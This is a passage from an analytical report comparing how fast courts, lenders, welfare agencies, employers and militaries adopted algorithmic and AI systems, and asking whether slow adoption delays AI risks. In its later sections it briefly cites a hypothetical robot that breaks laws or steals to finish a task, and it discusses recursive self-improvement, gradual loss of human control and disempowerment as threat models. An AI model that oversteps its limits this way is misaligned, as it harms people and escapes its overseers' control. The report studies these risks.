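| Hiring | 2020 for ranking résumés, 2025 for interviews | 1990s, for keyword searches | Not reached; at most 7.4% of US firms used AI for human resources in early 2026 | Unknown |
| Military targeting | 2024 at the latest, by staff needed per target | 2017, for Maven | All US regional commands by March 2026 | Maven reportedly supported almost all strikes on Iran; AI's share of the targeting is unknown |

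Parole scores took at least 28 years to spread from their first use to half of the states. Credit scoring took about 20 years to reach most large lenders, and Maven took about nine to reach every regional command. Most federal judges who answered the survey had tried AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release.

These figures suggest that adoption is speeding up, but fast adoption is not new. In the 1990s, most of a group of large American banks adopted small-business credit scoring within about two and a half years, and Michigan automated its fraud findings all at once in 2013.

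The more recent dates also use a looser standard for adoption. A state that adopted a parole score had chosen to use it for a whole class of decisions, while a judge who has tried a chatbot once counts as a user. By a stricter standard, such as half of judges using AI every week, AI use was not yet widespread in the federal courts by December 2025.

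## Why does adoption lag in some places and leap in others?

Half of US states probably took more than 50 years to adopt a parole score, while Michigan automated its fraud findings in a single step. Possible reasons for the difference include the stakes of a decision, who bears the consequences of mistakes, the number of cases, budgets, professional discretion, shortages of skilled staff, and the law. Each implies that some of the five fields should have moved faster than others, so we can check it against what happened.

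### Do high stakes slow adoption?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI spreads more slowly where it could be dangerous. Developers can improve a dangerous system only by trying it in the real world, and safety limits how far they can extend each trial. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of games against itself to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to go through a similar cycle of trial and improvement. They expect AI to keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes are serious.

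Their main evidence is the list of about 50 uses of prediction, most of which run on decades-old regression. The list comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and others, 2023), an earlier paper they wrote with two colleagues. The team looked for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future to help decide how to treat that person. They read 387 documents, including the top 100 New York Times search results for "algorithm", papers from a 2021 machine-learning conference, and descriptions of contests and datasets on Kaggle, a data-science website, and found 47 possible uses.

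A use could be listed because someone had deployed it, because Kaggle had a dataset for it, or because an academic paper had suggested it. The list shows where people want to use prediction, but it is a poor sample for measuring how quickly institutions adopt it, because some of the uses may never have been deployed.

The definition also leaves out the fastest adoptions in welfare and war. Wang and colleagues excluded an Indiana system that decided welfare eligibility with hand-written rules, because it neither used machine learning nor predicted the future. Robodebt and MiDAS would be excluded for the same reasons. Maven would be excluded too, because it recognises objects in images and doesn't forecast what a person will do. All three affected people's income or lives, yet Australia, Michigan and the Pentagon still used them on a large scale.

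Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Robodebt used simple division, so it isn't evidence of how quickly institutions adopt advanced methods. That is fair, but it narrows their claim, since high stakes may slow the adoption of complex models without slowing automation. The same reply is harder to make about Maven, which uses computer vision and a large language model.

Old methods may also survive because newer ones offer little improvement. FICO found that complex models predicted only slightly better than regression, and kept regression because people could interpret it. We can't tell from this whether FICO would have switched if the complex models had been much better.

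Epic's sepsis tool, which the essay uses to show why complex models are risky, is also an example of fast adoption. Epic released it in 2017, and it spread to hundreds of American hospitals over the next five years. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the tool scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021 independent researchers measured 0.63. Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version after critical news reports, but by then hospitals had already used it on patients.

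Wang and colleagues did not set out to measure speed. They argued that predictive systems are illegitimate by default unless the developer can show how a system avoids seven flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- Developers can often measure only a stand-in for what they care about, such as arrests instead of crimes.
- The people a system judges may differ from those in its training data.
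- Much of what happens to individuals is unpredictable.
- Error rates differ between groups.
- People have no easy way to contest a decision.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score.

In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the data used to build the tool, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.

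An institution that checked for these flaws before buying a system might well wait. But Wang and colleagues describe institutions that deployed such systems and later discarded them. They report that Oregon, for example, withdrew a child-welfare tool after criticism of Allegheny County's similar one. The eight systems they studied most closely can't show how common such withdrawals are, because they chose only systems still in use.

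### Who pays for mistakes?

Institutions seem likely to adopt AI more readily when its mistakes harm other people instead of themselves. Lenders lose money on many of their own mistakes, while the mistakes of welfare agencies and armed forces can fall on claimants and people under fire.

However, this explanation can fit almost any outcome. One could say that lenders automated early because they lost money on their own mistakes, and that welfare agencies did because they suffered little from theirs. The explanation is testable only if it predicts one direction. If it predicts that institutions move slowly when they suffer from their own mistakes, parole fits, since boards feared blame for releasing dangerous men, but lending doesn't, since lenders automated early despite their losses.

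Who is harmed by a system's errors is a better guide to how carefully an institution tests it. Lenders test their scorecards before using them, while Australia and Michigan never showed that their software worked as well as their staff. Allegheny County is an exception, because it tested its tool on past calls even though errors would mostly harm families.

People's power to object also affects how long a bad system lasts. Robodebt survived for more than four years partly because each tribunal ruling helped only the person who had appealed. A lender with a bad scorecard, by contrast, would see its losses rise within a year or two, even if no customer complained.

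### Volume, feedback and budgets

Lending is the best evidence that the number of cases matters, because the same banks used credit scoring for their many small consumer loans and left large corporate loans to human judgment. Volume could also explain adoption in welfare and in the war on Iran, where planners had to process hundreds of targets a day.

Hiring fits the volume explanation less well. Large employers receive huge numbers of applications, but at most 7.4% of American firms used AI for human resources in early 2026. Most firms are small and hire few people, so low volume may still explain why they have not adopted it. Adoption figures for large employers alone would show whether it does.

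An institution that doesn't look for errors can adopt a system without good feedback, and welfare agencies and the Pentagon both adopted systems without it. Feedback helps an institution keep a system accurate, and quick feedback may also help explain early adoption in lending, since lenders find out within two years whether a loan decision was right.

Tight budgets can both encourage and hinder adoption, because a poor institution may want AI more than a rich one but be less able to run it. One public-sector participant told Yu and colleagues that the field was "chronically underfunded, underresourced, understaffed, and overworked", which made people want tools to do more with less. Another said that agencies and non-profits had limited capacity to maintain complex models.

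Harcourt claims that parole boards lacked the money for statistical methods, yet other agencies automated quickly to save money. One reason for the difference is that agencies short of money adopted tools when someone else supplied them or the savings covered the cost. The Arnold Foundation gave courts a ready-made bail score, and Michigan could offset the cost of MiDAS by cutting about 400 jobs. Parole boards in the 1930s had no outside supplier and no promise of savings.

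### Discretion and liability

Yu and colleagues studied why people with access to AI do or don't use it. They contacted 58 people and interviewed the 16 who agreed. Only two worked in law and four in the public sector, and none were lenders, recruiters or soldiers.

One study grouped participants' answers into four factors: the decision-maker's background, their view of the model, the consequences for them, and the effects they expect on other people. Personal consequences mattered a great deal to lawyers and clinicians. A legal participant thought judges might avoid AI because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" if they later ran for office. A clinician with expensive malpractice insurance did not want to follow an algorithm's instructions unless its makers also took on the liability. Some vendors offer to compensate law firms for chatbot errors, but the lawyer is still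 responsible to the client.

Scores also fit awkwardly into court procedure. If a probation officer testifies that a defendant is likely to reoffend, the defence can cross-examine the officer. The same participant pointed out that a defence lawyer has no comparable way to question a score.

In one case study, participants from journalism, law and the public sector described wide use of AI for e-discovery (searching and sorting large collections of documents), while those from medicine said clinicians seldom used AI tools. The stakes are high in law too, since a missed document can lose a case. But lawyers trusted the tools to speed up research, which saved money for clients who pay by the hour. Clinicians already had validated alternatives and doubted that the AI tools added much.

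People may use AI more when its output is easy to check. One public-sector participant was comfortable asking AI for a spreadsheet formula because a wrong formula would fail at once. If this holds for judges, we would expect them to use AI more for research than for forecasts or drafting. The federal survey partly supports this, since far more judges used AI for legal research than for drafting rulings. A judge can look up a citation in a minute, but must repeat much of the reasoning to check a draft opinion.

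Across the five fields, adoption was generally faster where individual officials had little discretion. Judges and hiring managers can usually ignore a tool. Military officers work under orders, and in fully automated MiDAS cases no employee made the decision. But limited discretion can be a result of automation as well as a cause of it. Loan officers had wide discretion in 1958, and lenders reduced it by introducing scorecards.

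Staff discretion also seems to have more effect on how much staff rely on a tool than on whether an agency buys it. Allegheny County gave its tool to every call screener at once, although the screeners could still disagree with most scores.

### Staff and contracts

Brookings blames slow federal adoption partly on a shortage of skilled staff. It found that about 1,600 of more than 56,000 ads for technical jobs since 2016, or just under 3%, mentioned AI. The share rose to about 8% in 2024. Hiring then fell, and agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and the report's publication in April 2026.

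The federal budget process adds delay because it begins a year and a half before the money becomes available, so agencies must guess at least that far ahead what AI will be able to do and what it will cost.

Among AI uses in the federal inventory whose developers are known, contractors were involved in 72% of those in full deployment, compared with about half of those not yet deployed. Agencies may be able to build a prototype on their own but need a supplier to run it at scale. Or agencies may be getting better at building systems themselves, so newer projects rely less on contractors. The inventory alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

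Talent shortages explain some slow federal projects better than they explain differences between the five fields, because Michigan and the Pentagon could both buy expertise from companies. Even with that expertise, the Pentagon's Maven took nearly nine years to reach every regional command.

Technologists who had expanded pilot projects told Brookings that they needed a supportive supervisor and room to experiment. White House directives also gave them cover. Kentucky's default seems to have worked similarly for judges, who could share the blame for a release with the legislature. In both cases, people became more willing to act on a system once a higher authority took some of the responsibility.

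Narayanan and Kapoor also stress how long organisations take to change their habits. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. The Army made a similar change with Maven when it moved the steps between finding a target and ordering a strike onto one screen. Parole boards that only added a score to an existing file had much less to gain.

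### The EU and Colorado laws

The EU's AI Act classes many systems used in courts, credit, public benefits and hiring as high-risk, and exempts those used only for military purposes. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the act as an example of how regulation enforces limits on how fast AI is adopted for dangerous uses, but these duties have not begun.

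| Rule | Original start of duties | Current start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| EU high-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Colorado's duties for AI in consequential decisions | 1 February 2026, under the 2024 law | 1 January 2027, under the 2026 law | 11 months |

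Missing technical standards were one reason for the European delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Under the act, a system is presumed to comply if it follows official standards. The European Commission asked two standards bodies to write them in 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Without the others, a company must work out for itself what the law requires.

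Parliament approved the postponement in June 2026 (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Raposo, who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU merely bought itself time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

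Colorado's 2024 act sought to prevent algorithmic discrimination by placing duties on companies that develop or use AI. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May, before it took effect. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new version as less concerned with the technology and more with its results.

Under the new law, a company must tell people when it uses a covered system. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language, and the person can ask for a human review. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed before taking legal action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

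Legal uncertainty deterred some of the people Yu and colleagues interviewed, and the Colorado law settles part of it. According to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary of the state's 2026 legislation, courts will divide fault for unlawful discrimination between the developer and the company using the tool. The developer is not liable if its customer used the tool in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or agreed to. This may reassure developers, but it could make cautious employers more reluctant to use the tools.

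Companies are still asking for more time. Colorado's attorney general issued draft rules on 6 October 2026 and promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. Technology and banking groups also objected to the tight schedule, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. These requests show that businesses expect compliance to be difficult, but they are not evidence that any company has delayed using AI.

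Neither set of duties was in force by early December 2026, so enforcing them cannot have slowed adoption. Companies may have held back in anticipation, but they also had a reason to hurry, because the AI Act as first passed mostly exempted high-risk systems already in use before its start date, unless their design later changed significantly.

Older laws have more clearly slowed adoption. Austria's data protection authority stopped the employment service's system in 2020, just before its national launch. There is less evidence that legal clarity speeds adoption. American credit law recognised statistical scoring only after some lenders had used it for about 15 years, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when they were already doing so.

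Some laws may change how institutions use AI more than how much they use it. California's rules on automated decisions, which begin on 1 January 2027, cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer can stay outside the rules if a reviewer understands the tool's output, considers it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's law covers a tool that only assists a decision, if it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The same résumé-ranking software could therefore be covered in Denver but not in Los Angeles.

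### Staff who use AI without permission

Generative AI doesn't need a contract, a linked database or a supervisor's support, so most of the obstacles above do not apply to it. In American courts, for example, risk scores took decades to spread, while chatbots took only a few years. Judges' independence may explain both, because it is hard to make judges follow a score or to stop them and their clerks from using a chatbot.

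Staff may use AI unofficially without it becoming part of how their organisation works. Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 AI and technology leaders at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations in spring 2025 for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*. Individual staff used AI, but the organisations did not turn this into shared practice. The leaders blamed scattered data, a lack of expertise, inertia, ethical concerns and dependence on vendors. Eleven of the 15 worked for environmental groups, so the finding may not apply to courts or welfare offices.

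### Scoring the five fields

The table shows the pace each explanation predicts for each field. A field counts as fast if about half of its institutions were using a system within 20 years of its first use. The welfare rating covers the agencies in Michigan, Australia, the Netherlands and Allegheny County, and the court rating covers risk scores. The table omits staff shortages and unofficial use because no comparable figures exist for all five fields.

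| Explanation | Courts | Lending | Welfare | Hiring | Targeting | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed pace** | Slow | Fast | Fast | Slow | Fast | |
| Severe harm from mistakes slows adoption | Slow | Fast | Slow | Fast | Slow | 2 of 5 |
| Institutions that suffer from their own mistakes are slower | Slow | Slow | Fast | Slow | Fast | 4 of 5 |
| Quick feedback speeds adoption | Slow | Fast | Slow | Fast | Slow | 2 of 5 |
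| Many similar cases speed adoption | Slow | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | 4 of 5 |
| Pressure to save time or money speeds adoption | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | 3 of 5 |
| Professional discretion slows adoption | Slow | Fast | Fast | Slow | Fast | 5 of 5 |
| A lack of AI-specific duties speeds adoption | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | 3 of 5 |

Professional discretion fits every field, but this is weak evidence that it is the cause. If someone scored each of seven explanations by tossing a coin for every field, the chance that at least one would fit all five is

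1 − (1 − 1/32)⁷ ≈ 20%

Anyone filling in the table today knows how each field turned out, which makes a good fit easier to find. Some entries are debatable. Hiring, for example, could be called fast if keyword filters count as automated screening. Discretion would then fit four of the five fields, and the number of similar cases would fit all of them.

Severe harm and quick feedback predict the same pace as each other in every field, so comparing these fields cannot separate the two explanations. Pressure to save money and a lack of AI-specific duties predict fast adoption everywhere, so neither can explain why the fields differ. The welfare agencies are also a biased sample, because three of the four became well known through scandals, while agencies that considered automation and decided to wait attract much less attention.

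### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Better evidence would come from institutions that make the same decision but differ only in whether they bear the losses from their mistakes. For example, some mortgage lenders keep their loans and others sell them. The borrower has as much at stake either way, but a lender that keeps the loan also keeps the risk of default. If bearing those losses makes institutions careful, lenders that keep their loans should test new models for longer before using them.

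California's rules could help isolate the effect of law because they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue. Researchers could compare how often firms just above and below that revenue level use AI to choose among applicants, before and after January 2027. They would have to exclude firms below it that the rules cover for other reasons, such as handling the personal data of at least 100,000 people.

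Food stamps could provide the clearest test of whether budget pressure speeds adoption. Under the 2025 law, the share of benefits a state must pay rises in steps with its error rate, starting at 6%. A state at 6.1% can face a large bill that a state at 5.9% avoids, although both follow the same federal rules and serve similar people. If states just above a step buy AI tools sooner than those just below it, pressure to save is the likely reason. Few states will be close to a step in any given year, so researchers would probably need several years of data.

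## Does slow adoption delay the risks from AI?

Slow adoption can delay only the risks that depend on adoption. If a court doesn't use risk scores, it can't jail someone because of a faulty one. But that doesn't stop a fraudster from using a chatbot, or an AI company from using its own models to build stronger ones.

### The argument that there is time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for reassurance in "AI as Normal Technology", their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It runs roughly as follows:

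1. AI does good or harm mainly when people deploy it, and much less when researchers develop it.
2. Before anyone can deploy a new method, companies have to build products and institutions have to change how they work.
3. Where mistakes are costly, this takes decades.
4. Institutions and regulators therefore have time to notice problems and respond.

The essay concludes that governments should build resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected developments, instead of taking drastic steps to restrict AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

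Even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, they say, the pace of deployment would still limit the effects. They apply the same reasoning to misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it a more important job.

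Evidence from the five fields is mixed on whether institutions try AI in less critical work before relying on it. Lenders and Allegheny County tested their tools first, but Robodebt and Maven went into use before anyone had shown that they were as accurate as the people doing the work. Institutions can choose to skip such trials.

The essay also says there had been no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks. It excludes military AI and predates the war on Iran. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS are counterexamples only if simple automation counts as AI.

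Other critics dispute the comparison with earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that is the reason, it isn't evidence against any of the four steps.

### Where its authors stood in November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation to study how society can adapt to AI. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society.

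Kapoor and his co-authors place their position on a chart of how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Some AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and his co-authors want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. For example, if clinical trials delay new drugs, they would ask how to make trials faster instead of accepting the delay.

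The 2025 essay mostly treated slow adoption as a fact that gives society time. The 2026 piece agrees that slowing change can provide valuable time, but it objects to preserving the status quo for its own sake and says institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. The extra time helps only if someone uses it, but Illinois left some of its parole tables unchanged for years, and the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI.

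Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. The 2025 essay described a gradual increase in automation as more likely than a single decisive moment. They now want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, partly as an early warning.

### What each risk waits for

| Risk | What has to happen first | Example | Does slow adoption delay it? |
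|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful decisions | One institution uses a faulty system | Michigan's false fraud findings | Yes, until the first institution uses it |
| Gradual loss of human control | Many institutions come to depend on AI | Agencies that can no longer do their work without it | Yes, probably by the most |
| Misuse by outsiders | Someone gets access to a capable model | Personalised phishing emails | No, and slow defenders may make it worse |
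| Automated AI research | An AI company uses its own models | Agents that run experiments for the next model | No |

A system can make wrongful decisions before it is widely used. Parole scores took more than 33 years to reach half of the American states, but they reached Illinois in four or five, and prisoners there were exposed to any errors from the start. Michigan alone wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The time a system takes to reach half of all institutions therefore overstates how long people are safe from a bad system, although it is a fair guide to how many people the system can reach.

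Gradual loss of control requires widespread use of AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route, in which better AI leads to widespread use, employers replace workers, and people can no longer afford basic necessities. No single system or event causes the disaster, so slow adoption in a few cautious sectors could delay it.

Outsiders can misuse AI without waiting for institutions to adopt it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes an attacker who collects details from social media, writes a tailored email to a company's employee and then uses the password the employee gives away. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a thief, so the essay argues that training models to refuse is unlikely to prevent much of this misuse. It favors email filters, browser warnings, staff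 training and AI tools that help defenders find weaknesses in their own software.

But defenders have to adopt all of these. A hospital that takes years to install a better filter is exposed for those years, while an attacker can start using AI with only an account. Slow adoption protects patients from untested diagnostic tools, but it leaves them less safe from this risk.

### AI use inside AI companies

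Automated AI research could be dangerous in two ways even if no court, bank or army adopts AI. It could make every later capability arrive sooner, including dangerous ones, and it could give AI systems a large role in building their successors while people understand less of the work.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. The company says rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision must depend on keeping human control.

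In November OpenAI published a more detailed account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Without anyone stepping in, its agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

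AI agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgment. When asked about certain ideas behind one model, GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

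OpenAI researchers use AI much more heavily than any court or welfare office does. The average researcher had agents running for a combined total of about 46 hours each day, eleven times as much as before. Median use cost $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Running time measures activity, so these figures can't show how much of the work was useful.

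The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself gave some of the ratings. Few adoptions in the five fields were as quick. AI companies face almost none of the obstacles that slowed parole boards, because they build the tools they use, employ people who understand them and can rerun a failed experiment without harming an outsider.

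METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks looking into whether this use was speeding up progress at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. On those figures, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help:

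1.9 − 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.2

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If growth in computing power stays the same, better methods must arrive three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

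rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling the rate with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which leads Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, to a very uncertain estimate of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If the effect compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

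Each step adds an assumption, and the starting figure comes from tasks with clear answers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If the next advance depends on choosing which vague idea deserves a year's work, speed on well-defined tasks may soon stop helping. However, Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

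In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe from this use, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra reads METR's findings as a sign that the company has already crossed that threshold.

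Using a model to build its successor is a form of deployment, and one company can approve it alone. This weakens the normal-technology argument that a model inside a laboratory affects few people until someone deploys it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the claim that companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. Regulators who wait to see how AI behaves in ordinary use would learn about these models late.

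### A toy model of the delay

A simple model can show how much of the risk slow adoption holds back. Harm begins when a system is feasible and the necessary institutions have taken it up:

year harm begins = year of feasibility + adoption lag

The dates in this table are invented. The lag is 30, 10 or 2 years for risks that depend on an institution adopting AI, and zero for other risks.

| Risk | Feasible | Lag of 30 years | Lag of 10 years | Lag of 2 years |
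|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful decisions by a new kind of system | 2026 | 2056 | 2036 | 2028 |
| Gradual loss of human control | 2036 | 2066 | 2046 | 2038 |
| Misuse by outsiders | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Automated AI research | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |

Shortening the adoption lag from 30 years to two brings the risks in the top two rows forward by 28 years. The dates in the bottom two rows don't change, so slow adoption by courts doesn't delay the risks from misuse or automated research.

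If automated research doubles the speed of progress from 2028, the eight years of work that remained before 2036 take four, and the systems that could lead to a loss of control are feasible in 2032. With a lag of 30 years, harm begins in 2062 instead of 2066, which cuts the wait from 2026 by a tenth, from 40 years to 36. With a lag of two years, it falls by a third, from 12 years to eight. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that faster research matters less when adoption is slow.

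This conclusion depends on the lag staying long. The lag might shrink if AI agents could also do the work of adoption, such as connecting old databases or training staff. With faster research and a lag of ten years, harm would begin in 2042, 24 years earlier than in the original example, mostly because of the shorter lag.

Defences can be put in the same terms. If attackers and defenders can both use a new kind of AI from 2027, and attackers start at once, the defenders are exposed for as long as their own lag lasts:

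years exposed = defenders' lag − attackers' lag

A two-year lag leaves them exposed until 2029, and a ten-year lag until 2037. A software company can sometimes protect millions of customers with one update, so many real lags will be shorter. Equipment that nobody updates could stay exposed for longer.

The model gives only the year harm begins, not how severe it is. It also assumes that a system can do no harm before it works, but Robodebt did harm without working.

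### Competition and war

The estimate of a 30-year lag assumes that nobody rushes to deploy AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that companies sometimes race to deploy unsafe products, but describes this as an old problem with known solutions. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies neglected safety while other people paid for the accidents, and the essay argues that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks.

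Regulators need time to do this, and the essay concedes that they could act too late if adoption were very rapid. It argues that countries have no straightforward reason to race to deploy AI, because a country that deploys it carelessly suffers most of the accidents itself. It compares AI with nuclear power, which did not set off a race like the one for nuclear weapons.

The same reasoning predicts that militaries will race to adopt AI, because a mistaken strike usually kills people in another country, while delay endangers a commander's own troops. The use of Maven against Iran fits that prediction. Governments can also leave their own citizens to bear the harm from mistakes, as Robodebt showed.

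Competition also gives each AI company a motive to automate its research before the others do. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is more concerned with races to deploy AI than with races to develop it, so it is less useful on this point.

### Institutions that fall behind

Slow adoption can also create risk. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in using AI. As AI improves, a growing gap could leave the government unable to respond to the most serious dangers and could undermine the legitimacy of democratic institutions.

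A growing share of federal complaints appears to be AI-written, while few judges use AI every week. The parties can now produce documents more easily, but judges still have to check them at much the same speed as before. A similar gap between a regulator and the companies it regulates would be more dangerous, because the companies could change their systems faster than the regulator could examine them.

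Federal agencies have sped up their adoption of AI, but Brookings found in 2026 that a handful of large agencies account for most of it. A small agency that oversees a risky industry may still use little AI.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that *The AI Adoption Gap* needed to say more about the downsides, starting with the government's growing dependence on AI systems. This is a reasonable concern when the government gets its AI from the same companies whose activity it needs to oversee, because a regulator that relies on a company's model to check that company's work becomes faster but somewhat less independent.

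The two concerns can be partly reconciled, because agencies would use AI for different things. Faster uptake would help a regulator search documents or test software for flaws, where an official can check the result. The case for faster uptake is much weaker for automating decisions about individuals, where the welfare scandals happened. An average adoption rate for "government" doesn't distinguish between these uses.

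### Unused capability taken up suddenly

AI keeps improving while an institution waits, so the gap between the tools it uses and the tools available grows, and the institution may later close that gap all at once. An office that adopts new tools every year encounters their faults a few at a time, while one that waits ten years and then buys the latest system encounters them all together, with staff who have never worked with AI.

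Crises often trigger adoption. A corruption scandal led Illinois to adopt its parole score, and a pandemic backlog led Nevada to look for software to draft unemployment rulings. A crisis also leaves less time for testing. A government that had barely used AI could rush to install advanced systems after an attack or an economic shock, when its officials would be least able to judge them. Governments could prepare by training teams of experts and having them try out systems before an emergency.

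Rapid adoption doesn't have to end badly. In the 1990s, large American banks adopted small-business credit scoring very quickly, without a scandal like Robodebt. This was probably because many of them had been scoring consumers for decades, and each could quickly see its mistakes in its own losses. Governments rarely have both experience with a similar tool and quick evidence of mistakes.

Generative AI makes this kind of leap easier, because an agency can give a chatbot to thousands of employees without building a tool for each particular job. In the toy model, the lag for institutions could then fall from decades to a couple of years without a change in the law.

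### The risk from adoption that succeeds

The welfare scandals came from faulty systems, and their victims could eventually show the faults. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even AI systems that work well could gradually reduce people's influence over the economy, the state and culture, possibly leading to an existential catastrophe. This could happen, it argues, without a sudden advance in AI or any openly hostile system.

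Governments have always needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies have always needed workers and customers, so both have had reasons to take some account of what people want. The argument is that those reasons weaken if AI does more of the work. Each step can be sensible by itself. For example, an agency that uses AI to decide claims faster and more accurately serves the public better than one that refuses. But after many such steps, officials may be unable to run the agency without AI or to explain its decisions, and the people affected may have little power to change it.

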